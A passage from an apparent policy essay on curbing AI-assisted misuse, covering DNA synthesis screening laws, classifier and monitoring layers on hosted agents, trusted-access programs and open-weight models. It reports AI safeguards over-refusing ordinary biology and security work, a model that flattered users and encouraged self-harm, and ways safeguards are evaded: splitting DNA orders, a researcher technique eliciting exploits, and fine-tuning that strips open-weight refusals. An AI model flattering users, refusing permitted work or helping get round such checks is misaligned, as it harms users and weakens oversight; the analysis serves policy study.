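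Industry representatives replied that the buyer was a genuine biosecurity organization and that selling such fragments was legal. The buyer's legitimacy makes the test weaker evidence about customer checks, since a supplier who looked the buyer up could reasonably have felt reassured. It is a poorer defence of the sequence comparison, because suppliers should question anyone who orders pieces of a virus that killed tens of millions of people.

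The test also shows how suppliers handle orders from people who know how to disguise them. A loner without that knowledge might do much worse, but an unrestricted agent could supply some of it. The best reason to side with Amodei is that controls on materials therefore depend partly on what agents will do for their users.

Many suppliers want a stricter law. In ARI's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2025* (2026), a campaign document, Emily Leproust, chief executive of the DNA manufacturer Twist Bioscience, says that the vast majority of companies are good actors but some are not. Careful companies bear costs that careless competitors avoid. In June 2026 leaders of American DNA manufacturers and the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter calling for mandatory screening, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic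 Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). The manufacturers' support is more persuasive than that of the AI companies, which had an obvious interest in a safeguard somebody else would operate, because the manufacturers would have to do the screening themselves.

### Who has to screen

No federal law requires every American supplier to screen its orders. The White House issued a narrower policy on 5 November 2026, which the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit, explains in NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research will have to buy synthetic DNA and RNA from certified suppliers. To qualify, a supplier must:

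- verify its customers;
- send each order through a screener that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified;
- report flagged orders;
- keep records for at least eight years.

The policy comes fully into force in October 2027. Violators can lose their funding immediately and stay ineligible for up to five years.

Privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals can still buy from any supplier. A disturbed loner is unlikely to have a federal grant, so the policy guards against him only if suppliers choose to screen everybody. Many leading American biotech firms have already adopted screening standards, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2026), but NTI points out that a supplier with only private customers has little reason to pay for screening.

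The policy could also change quickly. In May 2025, a new administration ordered agencies to revise or replace a 2024 framework, and this policy, which replaces it, came out 15 months after the deadline. A later president could revise it again, and NIST's work on it depends on funding.

California's *AB 1864* (GovBuddy, 2026), which the governor signed on 30 September, covers more buyers because it applies to any supplier that makes synthetic DNA in the state or sells it to a customer there, whoever pays for the research. Suppliers must follow the 2024 federal framework and publish a statement that they do. The attorney general can seek up to $5,000 for each day of a violation. But the law fixes the standard at the September 2024 version, so California will rely on suppliers' own statements while the federal government moves to testing. The Scientist's *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to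 the Honor System* warns that buyers could easily get around a patchwork of state rules.

Two bills in Congress would go further. According to PolicyRisk's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), the Senate bill would require suppliers to screen orders, verify customers and undergo audits, with penalties of up to $750,000 for organizations. The House bill was still in committee when NTI urged Congress to merge the bills and pass the result early in 2027.

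Other governments have taken different approaches. Britain issued voluntary screening guidance in October 2024. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a Biotech Act that would require checks on sales of risky biotechnology products, including synthetic DNA, but it will become law only if the European Parliament and the member states agree to it. China's Biosecurity Law, in force since 2021, requires buyers to register purchases of listed equipment and biological agents, and bars individuals from owning them. The law itself does not specify how DNA suppliers should screen sequences, though some large Chinese suppliers follow the industry's voluntary code.

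Hopkins (2026) suggests in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that American rules may spread without a treaty, because foreign suppliers will want to keep their American customers. Suppliers with no American customers don't have that incentive.

### Gaps in coverage

Critics have found several gaps in the new American policy. 王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, relays scientists' comments to the journal Science, including Esvelt's warning that someone could spread orders over several suppliers, none of which would see the whole. The Senate bill tries to address this by requiring suppliers to support a way of detecting split orders that protects customers' privacy.

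Benchtop synthesizers, which make DNA in the buyer's laboratory, are another gap. Under the new policy, a machine must not run any job that a verified screener hasn't authorized, with limited exceptions for offline use. But Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University pointed out that this applies only to new machines. The policy encourages manufacturers to buy back or replace the many machines already in use, but doesn't require it. She added that the policy applies only in the United States, and that scientists can modify organisms without ordering new DNA.

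Gaps in screening matter more when a refused buyer can try another supplier. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets targets for 2030 that include more than 80 percent of suppliers screening both orders and customers, and 90 percent recognizing dangerous sequences in realistic tests. Suppose exactly 80 percent screen, and 90 percent of those would recognize a particular order. A malicious buyer who picks a supplier at random then has a 72 percent chance of being refused and a 28 percent chance of succeeding. If suppliers only refuse, the buyer can try again, and has a 63 percent chance of succeeding within three attempts. If the first refusal leads the police to stop the buyer, the chance stays at 28 percent.

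Reporting is therefore very valuable, but so is keeping malicious buyers from knowing which suppliers don't screen. If they know, 80 percent coverage hardly protects anyone, so Monrad and colleagues want policies to leave some uncertainty about which suppliers might let an order through. The federal policy reduces that uncertainty. CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2026) explains that the health department will publish a list of approved suppliers so that laboratories know where they can buy. A supplier missing from the list may still screen, but the list narrows a malicious buyer's search for one that doesn't.

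### Explosives, pathogens and nuclear material

Governments have restricted dangerous materials for decades, with mixed results. European Union rules bar the public from buying certain explosive precursors above set concentrations. Sellers must report suspicious transactions within 24 hours and keep records of sales to business customers for 18 months. These rules deny gardeners and hobbyists some products and create paperwork for shops.

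Two cases from 2011 show what such reports can do. In Texas, a chemical supplier and a freight company separately reported a suspicious order by a student, Khalid Aldawsari. The FBI arrested him before he could build a bomb, and he is serving a life sentence. In Norway, Anders Breivik bought fertilizer through a farming business he set up. His bomb in Oslo killed eight people, and he then killed 69 more in a shooting. Customs officials had given his name to the security service months earlier because of a small chemical purchase from abroad, but the service did not follow it up in time.

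American controls on pathogens also began after a suspicious order. In 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, a microbiologist with white supremacist links, obtained plague bacteria by mail from a respected culture collection. Possessing them was not a crime, so prosecutors charged him with fraud. Congress then regulated transfers of the most dangerous pathogens and toxins, known as select agents. After the anthrax letters of 2001, it required laboratories to register and the government to vet their staff. Laboratories must also record what they hold and who has access to it.

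These rules make it much harder for a stranger to obtain a pathogen from a laboratory, but they are weaker against insiders. If the FBI was right about Bruce Ivins, the anthrax came from a researcher who worked with it. The rules have also been expensive. Dias and colleagues (2010) estimated that funding per published paper on select agents rose two- to fivefold after the laws became stricter.

Controls on nuclear material have the best record, since no terrorist is known to have built a nuclear bomb. Plant operators keep accounts of their uranium and plutonium, and governments report these accounts to the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check them. The agency treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for one bomb. Few people have a legitimate use for that much, and making it takes an industrial plant that is hard to hide.

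DNA is like fertilizer in that it is cheap and many people have good reasons to buy it. It is worse in one way, because an organism can multiply from a tiny sample. But unlike with fertilizer, a reviewer can get some idea of what the buyer could do with the DNA by looking at the sequence ordered.

### How much central control this needs

Screening gives power to whoever maintains the list of dangerous sequences, decides which suppliers qualify and receives the reports. In the United States, these jobs will fall mainly to NIST, the health department and the FBI. Officials will also gain another way to pressure universities, because one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution. Eight years of order records could reveal a drug company's research plans, though cryptographic systems such as SecureDNA's can check a sequence against the list without revealing the order.

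Still, this is far less power than control over everyone's agent. A DNA supplier learns nothing about its customers' politics, friendships or business except what relates to their DNA orders. Screening orders also flags fewer innocent people, because far fewer people order DNA than use agents. If a million people ordered synthetic DNA and screening wrongly flagged one in 100 of them, reviewers would have 10,000 innocent customers to look into. That is a tenth of the number in the earlier example, in which a company monitored a billion agent users with an error rate a hundred times lower.

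The power would grow if governments tried to close every gap. RAND's analysts suggest pooling warning signs from AI companies, DNA suppliers and public agencies, which could expose a plotter whom each of them would miss alone. Pooling would also link what people ask their agents to what they buy, creating the kind of central record that controlling materials was supposed to avoid.

### Why it works poorly for cyberattacks

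Breaking into computers requires a computer, an internet connection and software. Billions of people have a computer and an internet connection, and anyone can copy software. Governments can restrict the chips that train and run the largest models, but an attack may need only a little rented computing power or a model that already runs on ordinary hardware.

Attempts to treat hacking tools as controlled goods have gone badly. In 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, under which more than 40 countries coordinate export controls, added "intrusion software" to its list. Security researchers protested that the wording would also stop them from sending each other details of flaws they needed to fix, and in 2017 the members agreed on exemptions for that work. Unlike a vial of plague bacteria, which is dangerous in most people's hands, code that demonstrates a flaw is often what a defender needs to repair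 it.

Most of the physical things worth controlling belong to the defender. A waterworks, for example, can keep its pumps off the internet or fit a mechanical limit that no software can override. These measures protect against any attacker, with or without AI, but each owner has to adopt them separately. On the attacker's side, there is little to control except the agent.

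## How safeguards on hosted agents work and who controls them

Most people use hosted agents, which run on the provider's servers, so the provider has several chances to stop misuse. Anthropic combines several kinds of safeguard in Claude Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5, which it released in June 2026.

### What happens to a dangerous request

Suppose someone asks Fable to help make a virus more contagious. Anthropic, like other developers, has trained its models to decline such requests. Training builds the refusal into the weights, so it works without anyone monitoring the conversation or keeping a copy. It would work even on a computer that the developer never sees, though people can train it out of an open-weight model. Its main weakness is that the model usually has no information beyond the conversation, so it can't check a user's claim to be developing a vaccine.

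Anthropic therefore adds classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that read requests and replies and can stop the main model from answering. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* explains that the classifiers screen each prompt before it reaches Fable, so they would probably block the request about the virus before Fable could give its trained refusal.

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how the company builds these safeguards. Staff write a "constitution", a set of rules about what to allow and what to block, then produce training examples from it and use them to train a classifier. Anthropic can change what all its users may ask by rewriting the rules and retraining the classifier, without altering Fable itself.

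Classifiers check everything the model reads, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*. This includes files, web search results, stored memories and material from connected services, as well as the user's own words. If an agent manages its owner's email, a message from a stranger can therefore trigger a block. This is still fairly mild surveillance, because the check is automatic and doesn't require anyone to store or look at the text.

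When a classifier blocks a request, Fable usually hands it to a weaker model instead of refusing. For biology requests, that model is currently Claude Opus 5. The user sees a notice, and a label shows which model wrote the answer. Routing makes the classifier's mistakes less harmful, since a student whose homework question looks suspicious still gets a good answer. But routing only prevents misuse if the weaker model can't do much harm, and the weaker models are improving too. Opus 5 therefore has its own safeguards and may also block the request.

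Some misuse is visible only across many requests, none of which looks alarming by itself, so the provider needs records to catch it. Anthropic keeps all traffic on its Mythos-class models for 30 days, a rule that at launch also covered business customers. The company promises to use the records only for safety, to log every time an employee looks at them, and to delete them after 30 days in almost all cases. C# Corner's *Safeguarding Claude* adds that Anthropic combines summaries of many conversations to find large-scale harms.

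If the automated systems flag something, an employee may read the conversation. The company can then warn the user or close the account, and in some cases it may tell the police. A user who loses an account can appeal, but only to the company that closed it.

| Layer | What it must see | Who sets the rule | Who can change it | What the user can contest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained refusal | The conversation, which only the model needs to read | The developer, during training | The developer, by training the model again | The user can explain the purpose to the model |
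| Classifier | Every request and reply, and everything the agent reads | The developer, in written rules | The developer, by retraining the classifier; governments can press for changes | The user can report an error or apply for verified status |
| Routing to a weaker model | The classifier's result and the conversation so far | The developer | The developer | The user can turn automatic switching off, but the request stays blocked |
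| Account monitoring | Stored records of many conversations, linked to an account | The developer | The developer; some large customers obtain exemptions | Very little, because the user may not know about a flag |
| Human review | The text of flagged conversations | The developer | The developer | Very little, for the same reason |
| Suspension | The account's history, and sometimes the user's identity | The developer, in its terms of use | The developer; a government can order it for whole groups | The user can appeal to the developer |

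Training a model to refuse harmful requests is the only safeguard that doesn't require ongoing surveillance of users. Classifiers have to inspect everyone's activity as it happens, and monitoring and human review also require a stored copy of it. People who fear surveillance might therefore prefer to rely on training alone, but then nobody would notice when the model failed to refuse. Companies combine several safeguards because none of them stops all misuse.

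### Who can change the rules

The developer sets the rule in every row of the table. Anthropic describes its general policy on catastrophic risks, the Responsible Scaling Policy, as voluntary, and three new versions took effect between 29 April and 8 July 2026. Users have no say in the policy, but Anthropic publishes each version with the changes marked, so outsiders can see what it has altered.

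Governments can also change the rules, as the withdrawal of Fable and Mythos in June 2026 showed. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the order gave no specific details of the security concern. The order barred foreign nationals, including those employed by Anthropic, from using the models.

The order was prompted by a report from Amazon researchers, who had got Fable to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to show how an attacker could exploit the flaw. Anthropic writes in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that many weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. It nevertheless trained a new classifier that blocks the researchers' technique in more than 99 percent of cases, and the government lifted the order after 18 days. The new classifier also interrupts harmless coding work more often.

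Anthropic has an interest in describing the breach as minor. But if its comparison with weaker models is right, the change did little to improve safety, because anyone could get the same help elsewhere. The order also left programmers in other countries with a more restrictive agent, though their own governments had no part in it. Anthropic has since promised to give the US government early access to its most advanced models and their safeguards so that officials can test both before release.

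In June, Anthropic did not know its users' nationalities, so Americans lost access along with everyone else, which gave the government a reason to settle the matter quickly. A future order might spare Americans, because a provider that has checked its users' passports can cut off foreigners alone.

### Costs and wrongful refusals

Amodei says classifiers account for close to 5 percent of the total cost of running some of Anthropic's models. An early version increased the computing needed to run a model by 23.7 percent, according to *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., 2025). A successful company can afford the 5 percent, but a competitor without classifiers could charge less or keep the difference.

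Most of the other drawbacks of safeguards affect users. Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, and calls this a "safety margin". The margin makes dangerous requests less likely to get through, and Anthropic made it much wider for Fable than for any earlier model.

At launch, the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5 percent of sessions on average, or fewer than 50,000 in every million. Anthropic meant to block some of those requests, so this figure isn't an error rate. But malicious users are so rare that nearly all of the interrupted sessions must have belonged to innocent people.

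Blocks are also spread unevenly around this average. A novelist may never see one, while a virologist may see one in almost every session. When Anthropic released Fable, its safeguards blocked nearly all biology, including questions about symptoms and laboratory results. In August, Anthropic rewrote the rules after consulting internal and external experts, and biology-related blocks fell by about 85 percent in its tests. By the company's own later standard, about that share of the biology blocks at launch had been unnecessary.

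Anthropic defends that choice by saying that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed Fable by weeks or months for everyone, including people who never ask about biology. This is a reasonable defence of a temporary restriction, and the company did relax it within two months of the launch. The remaining blocks are harder to fix because they aren't really mistakes, and a more accurate classifier would produce more of them. Fable still won't help with virology, toxicology or molecular design, since the same work can lead to a medicine or a weapon. For example, researchers developed the blood-pressure drug captopril from a component of snake venom that makes blood pressure crash.

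A classifier interrupts fewer people when it blocks a narrower range of subjects. The early version that Sharma and colleagues tested increased refusals of ordinary requests by only 0.38 percentage points. This figure is a share of requests and Fable's is a share of sessions, so the two aren't directly comparable, but much of the difference probably comes from Fable's far wider list of blocked subjects.

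Safeguards seem to wrongly block security work more often than biology. Anthropic charges users for biology requests blocked before Fable begins to answer, partly because biology is among the subjects with its lowest rates of wrongful blocking. It doesn't charge for security requests blocked at the same stage. The company says that charging discourages coordinated attacks on the safeguards, but it also means that biologists pay for requests the classifier wrongly blocks.

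Broad safeguards also make it harder for outsiders to evaluate a model. Several independent organizations could not fully evaluate Fable because it refused some of their test questions or passed them to a weaker model. Some evaluators withheld their private questions because they didn't want Anthropic to keep copies for 30 days. These evaluations mostly measured Fable's abilities rather than its safeguards, but governments and customers rely on such measurements to judge how dangerous a model is.

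### From Project Glasswing to trusted access

A provider can also decide who may use a model at all. Anthropic did this with Mythos Preview under Project Glasswing, starting with about 50 organizations and later inviting about 150 more. Anthropic says the later group is based in more than 15 countries, most of its members provide critical infrastructure to many others, and each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before joining. The company chose the members in consultation with the US government and the security industry.

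With Fable, Anthropic could divide access by subject instead. Everyone could use the model for most work, while Glasswing partners got Mythos 5, with the security safeguards lifted. After the June order, the US government let American organizations regain access to Mythos 5 before foreign partners. Engadget's *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model* cites a report that more than 100 institutions were on the list for access, including major corporations and government agencies.

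In August, Anthropic began offering Mythos 5 through its security product and announced that partners' tools would soon include it (*Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, 2026). This lets businesses benefit from the model without unrestricted access to it. The company also set up a $35 million fund for securing open-source software.

Trusted access, in which users apply and the provider checks their identity and purpose, is replacing hand-picked membership. In October, Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) divided the company's scheme for security professionals into three tiers:

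| Tier | Work it allows | Who can apply | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Analysing malicious software, responding to attacks, confirming suspected flaws | Individuals and organizations | Proof of identity and a description of the work |
| Red Team Access | Breaking into systems with the owner's permission, and building tools for it | Organizations, up to 75 people each | Proof of an established security team or testing business, plus background checks |
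| Specialized Access | Testing critical systems such as power grids and transfers between banks | Organizations, up to 25 people each | Authority to test such systems, and a joint review with the US government |

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* requires individuals to show a physical passport, driving licence or other government photo ID, and sometimes to take a live selfie. Organizations must also give their legal name, address and registration number. A small testing firm that wants Red Team Access must have been registered for at least a year, employ at least two testers with recognized certificates, and show a recent contract, test report or client reference.

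Even approved users may not carry out extortion, mass destruction of data or attacks that cause physical damage. Verification unlocks only security work that could be either defensive or criminal, so verified users get no extra help with biology.

OpenAI has similar schemes. AppSec Santa (2026), a security newsletter, reports that on 30 April OpenAI restricted its GPT-5.4-Cyber model to verified defenders. For biology, OpenAI offers less restricted models to "select institutions" that have service agreements with it, after considering their safety controls and intended uses. It admits that its ordinary safeguards can cause a lot of friction for researchers doing beneficial work. Anthropic now has a Life Sciences Verification Program too. In August it was still working with the US government to give biologists access to its strongest models, and had only begun to enrol participants.

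### Who is left out

Independent security researchers are better off than they were under Glasswing because they can apply as individuals. Anthropic aims to answer within two days, and the AppSec Santa newsletter describes a researcher whose work Claude blocked in the morning and who had approval by the afternoon. But individuals can get only the lowest tier, so a freelancer hired to break into clients' systems can't have the same tools as a testing firm that does the same work.

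An independent biologist has fewer options. OpenAI's scheme is for institutions, and Anthropic's discounted research plan, announced in August, is for laboratories whose head works at a university or nonprofit. Someone who has left academia to work on a neglected disease may have the skill but no institution to vouch for them.

Several of Anthropic's rules are harder on people in poorer countries, though none mentions a country's wealth. Applicants need a paid plan, and the higher tiers favour firms that can afford audits and certificates. The October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* adds that the company considers an organization's legal environment and the risk that it could be forced to hand over its access. These factors could count against an honest hospital because of a government it can't control. Blockport's *Anthropic, OpenAI Limit Access After Models Find Exploits*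 reports that Anthropic may also ban accounts that connect from places where it doesn't offer its services.

The World Bank estimates that about 800 million people have no official proof of identity. Few of them are security researchers, so the rules on payment, certificates and location probably exclude more people who could use the tools well than identity checks do.

People left out of a scheme can still benefit from it. When a Glasswing partner repairs a widely used program, users in every country become safer once they install the fix. But nobody in the scheme is likely to examine a billing system that one clinic in Malawi commissioned from a local programmer, and the people who could examine it are the least likely to qualify for the scheme.

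The case for excluding people is strongest in biology, and Righetti's estimates show roughly how strong it is. If agents enabled a billion untrained people to make a dangerous virus, about ten a year would try to use one as a weapon, based on his rate of 0.01 per million people a year. If only 100,000 verified biologists could make one, his higher rate for specialists, 0.3 per million, would give 0.03 attempts a year, or one every 33 years. The conclusion would reverse only if the true rate for specialists were more than 300 times his estimate.

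But verification can't detect a trusted person who later turns dangerous. Bruce Ivins, whom the FBI blamed for the anthrax letters, would have passed any of these checks. Providers therefore keep monitoring people after approving them. Anthropic requires members of its security programme to let it keep their data, and by default it also requires human review of automated flags. It can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies.

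Organizations already exempt from data retention for Fable or Mythos may use the programme internally without Anthropic keeping their data, and Anthropic plans to let others store the records on cloud systems they control. A freelance researcher who wants the same models has to let Anthropic keep the data.

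## Agents that no provider can watch or switch off

A freelance researcher who doesn't want Anthropic to keep their data can download an open-weight model instead. No company sees what the agent does, and no government can order a company to withdraw it. When Anthropic pulled Fable and Mythos in June 2026, every downloaded copy of an open-weight model kept working. Agents like this best fit the power-distributing rationale because no intermediary controls their use, but that also means nobody can stop one from helping a murderer.

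### Losing sight and losing control

When an agent runs in a private mode on the provider's servers, the provider can't read what the user and the agent do, but it can still retrain or replace the model, or close the account. Once people have downloaded the model's weights, the developer can do none of these things.

| Protection | Private mode on the provider's servers | Open-weight model on the user's own machine |
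|---|---|---|
| Leaving dangerous material out of training | Works | Works until someone teaches the model the material |
| Trained refusal | Works, and the provider can improve it | Works until someone removes it |
| Classifier, or routing to a weaker model | Works if it runs inside the private environment | The user can switch it off |
| Account monitoring and human review | Lost, except for data such as payments and login times | Lost |
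| Identity checks | Work | Cover only the first download, not later copies |
| Suspension or withdrawal | Possible, but the provider has little evidence to act on | Impossible |

Once people have downloaded an open-weight model, its developer cannot withdraw their copies. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, illustrate this with OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o. Outside testers found that the updated model flattered users and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. It could not have done that with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people download more than 3 million times a month.

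People can also remove the safeguards built into a downloaded model. Casper and colleagues write that thousands of open-weight text models already exist that were modified to disable their safeguards, and that enough further training can undo the safeguards on any model. Developers can only hope to make this difficult. An attacker doesn't need the skill to do it. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that an expert team can strip the safeguards once and publish the result for everyone else.

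A model's size still gives some protection. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has about 3 trillion parameters. Even stored at half a byte each, they need 1.5 terabytes of memory, dozens of times what a home graphics card has. Most people can therefore use the model only through a hosting company, which can keep records and turn customers away. But this protection doesn't last. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, models small enough for a home graphics card in August 2025 matched the best models from a year or less before.

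### Zuckerberg's private mode

In the Meta essay, Zuckerberg promises a "fully private mode" in which neither Meta nor any other provider can see a user's information or give anyone else access to it. He compares it to the encryption on WhatsApp. The mode would be a big change, since Meta's current policies let it train its AI on nearly every interaction, as Axios notes, though the company recently added an incognito mode.

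He also writes that AI companies should "work with law enforcement to help identify bad actors", but he doesn't explain how a company could identify someone whose conversations it cannot read.

Conversations with an agent are harder to keep private than WhatsApp messages, because a model has to read a request to answer it, while WhatsApp can deliver an encrypted message without reading it. A provider that wants to keep its own staff from seeing requests must run the model in a part of the processor that they can't access, and let the user's device check what software is running there. The more important difference for the police is that someone who receives a threat on WhatsApp can report it, while a conversation with an agent includes no other person who could report the user.

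Meta could tell the police who holds an account, how they paid and when they logged in without breaking its promise. These records would help investigators who already had a suspect but would rarely lead them to a new one, because a would-be killer's login times look like everyone else's.

A better option is to run a classifier inside the private environment. It could examine a user's whole history and block dangerous requests without reporting them to anyone. This would protect privacy and stop many attempts, but it wouldn't identify anyone. A blocked user could keep trying at no risk, and Meta would have to improve the classifier without seeing which attempts had got through. The classifier also couldn't detect a plot spread over several accounts.

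Letting the classifier send alerts to Meta would solve some of these problems, but it would break the promise. Even at the low error rate in the earlier example, the classifier would send about 100,000 false alerts, and people would have to read private conversations to sort them. Users would also have to trust whoever wrote the rules for alerts. Apple faced this objection in 2021, when it announced that iPhones would check photos for known images of child abuse before uploading them. Security researchers replied that governments could demand searches for other things, and Apple dropped the plan the following year. Cryptographic checks could show users which rules the classifier follows, but somebody would still have to choose those rules.

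Meta could also offer private mode only with a model that knows little about dangerous biology, and require anyone who wants help with virology to use a monitored one. Most people would have real privacy for their health, politics and business, and biologists would bear most of the burden. This seems the best of the compromises, though it still would not identify anyone who misused private mode. In biology, the police would then depend more on DNA suppliers, who can see an order even if the agent that placed it was in private mode.

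### Leaving dangerous material out of training

That compromise depends on whether developers can build a capable model that lacks particular knowledge. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) by training several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

The researchers first drew up a list of terms common in papers on dangerous biology. Software then searched every training document for those terms, and more than 90 percent of the documents passed. In the strictest version, the researchers removed all the rest. In a milder version, a small AI classifier read the flagged documents from the last phase of training, and the researchers put back the ones it judged harmless. The filtering used less than 1 percent as much computing power as the training.

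The filtered models did about as well as an unfiltered one on general tests and much worse on questions about dangerous biology. The researchers then tried to add the missing knowledge, using up to 10,000 training steps and about 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of relevant scientific text. This mostly didn't work, whereas safeguards that developers add after training usually fail within a few hundred steps.

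This is a strong result for such an inexpensive measure, but the tests used exam-style questions, which measure knowledge rather than the ability to coach someone through laboratory work. The retraining took about 17 hours on two high-end chips, and a well-funded group could retrain a model for much longer. The filtered models could also use dangerous information given to them, which matters because agents can search the web. None of the defences in the study held when the researchers both retrained a model and gave it documents containing such information.

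O'Brien and colleagues respond that if a search tool can find the information, a person could too, so the model adds little. That is fair for isolated facts but less convincing for the patient troubleshooting that worries Amodei, because a capable model might explain and apply a paper that a beginner could find without understanding.

Other attempts at filtering have had mixed results. Casper and colleagues report that one team found filtering ineffective for gpt-oss, and conclude that it works best when developers remove a whole scientific field, and less well for narrow topics or general tendencies such as toxicity. Removing a whole field also removes material vaccine researchers need. For hosted models, O'Brien and colleagues suggest giving trusted users a database of the missing material.

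Nobody has shown publicly that filtering works as well in very large models, which might infer the missing knowledge from harmless sources. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) cites encouraging work by Rathi and Radford, who found that filtering reduced ability in the targeted subject more in larger models than in smaller ones. But their largest model had 1.8 billion parameters, and Kimi K3.1 Pro has more than 1,600 times as many.

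Filtering is already the usual safeguard for specialized biological models, which work with genes and proteins instead of ordinary text. Evo 2's training data excludes the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms, and ESM3-open's excludes many viral proteins. The protein study trains models of several sizes and measures how much computing it takes to restore the lost ability. This is the right measure because a lone attacker could not afford to undo the safeguard if doing so took enough computing.

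Hacking is a harder case because attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge. Moonshot cut hacking data from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training before publishing the weights, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) then tested the model on three simulated computer networks. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes it as the first open-weight model to reach Mythos 5's level, though neither model could complete the hardest network. Kimi K3.1 Pro might have done better without the cuts, but they didn't keep it behind the best closed models of June.

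### How far open models trail

Estimates of the gap between open and closed models depend on what they measure. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, uses a general index of ability. He measures the time from the first day a publicly available closed model scored at least as well as an open model to the day the open model's weights came out. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* made a similar comparison for hacking alone.

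| Source | Ability | Open-weight model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro (China) | 64 days at release, 93 days by 3 December |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | Amazon Ergo (United States) | 175 days at release, 177 days by 3 December |
| AISI, December 2026 | Hacking | Kimi K3.1 Pro | About 5 months, from Mythos 5 in June to Kimi's weights in November |
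| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.3 (China) | 6–7 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro (China) | 4–7 months, down from 6–10 through most of 2025 |

So the best open model is about 3 months behind in general ability and 5 or 6 months behind in hacking. The real gap may be larger. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private. *How far behind are open models?*, an earlier analysis of 17 tests, found a gap of 4 to 6 months when the test questions were public but 8 to 10 months when they were secret, perhaps because developers can prepare for questions they have seen.

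A wide gap can also close quickly. In July, British and American government testers gave Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, an overall hacking score of 32.2 percent, while top American models averaged 76.2 percent (Shen, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). K3.1 Pro was later given different tests, so the scores don't show exactly how much it improved on K3.

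None of these estimates covers biology, where the gap matters most. Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, would give novices meaningful help with biological weapons. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro equals Claude Fable 5.1, a much later model, in general ability. Unless Moonshot also removed a great deal of biology from it, people can probably already download a model that offers as much help with biological weapons as Claude Opus 4.

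### Buying time

Restricting the best models can be useful even if dangerous abilities eventually spread, because it delays them. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between the first demonstration of an ability and the point when it becomes widely accessible (Cognitive Revolution, *Helen Toner*). At first only a few companies can afford to develop the ability, but then costs fall and others catch up. Society can use the intervening months to repair software, screen DNA orders and stock masks.

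In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner considers this more realistic and less authoritarian than trying to stop the spread permanently. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues had argued similarly in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) that controlling which systems exist and how they spread becomes less feasible as more developers can build them, and that it blocks good uses along with bad ones.

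The argument is persuasive about restrictions, since a temporary one gives whoever imposes it less power than a permanent one. But it depends on how well people use the time a restriction gives them. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview in April 2026, and Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November. By 2 November, the largest software companies had repaired a great deal, but volunteer maintainers had fixed only about one in eight of the flaws that Anthropic had reported to them.

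A software flaw can remain dangerous after developers fix it, until users receive the fix. In October, Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3, a model anyone can download, could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before the fixes reached users, for about $1,000 each. Browser makers could respond by sending fixes to users sooner after publishing them, which is the kind of change an adaptation period is meant to allow.

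Biological defences take much longer to put in place. The American rules on DNA orders come fully into force only in October 2027, and cleaning the air in a country's schools could take a decade. A gap of a few months is long enough to add a screening rule or buy respirators only if governments have already prepared.

Open-weight developers can add to the delay themselves. Z.AI, the Chinese company behind GLM-5.3, first gave the model to vetted security partners, then let customers use it on its servers, and finally published the weights. Tse and colleagues, some of whom work at Z.AI, recommend such staged releases for models with tolerable risks and no release for models above set danger thresholds. They would set those thresholds lower for open models than for closed ones. This is an encouraging position for a company that makes open models, but it is voluntary, so competitors could ignore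 it.

### What permanent prevention would take

Governments could ban the release of weights for models above some level of danger. To work permanently, the ban would have to cover every country with a capable developer. An American ban alone would have stopped the release of Amazon's Ergo but left people with Kimi K3.1 Pro, a better model. A permanent ban would also have to prevent theft and leaks, and it could do nothing about copies people already had.

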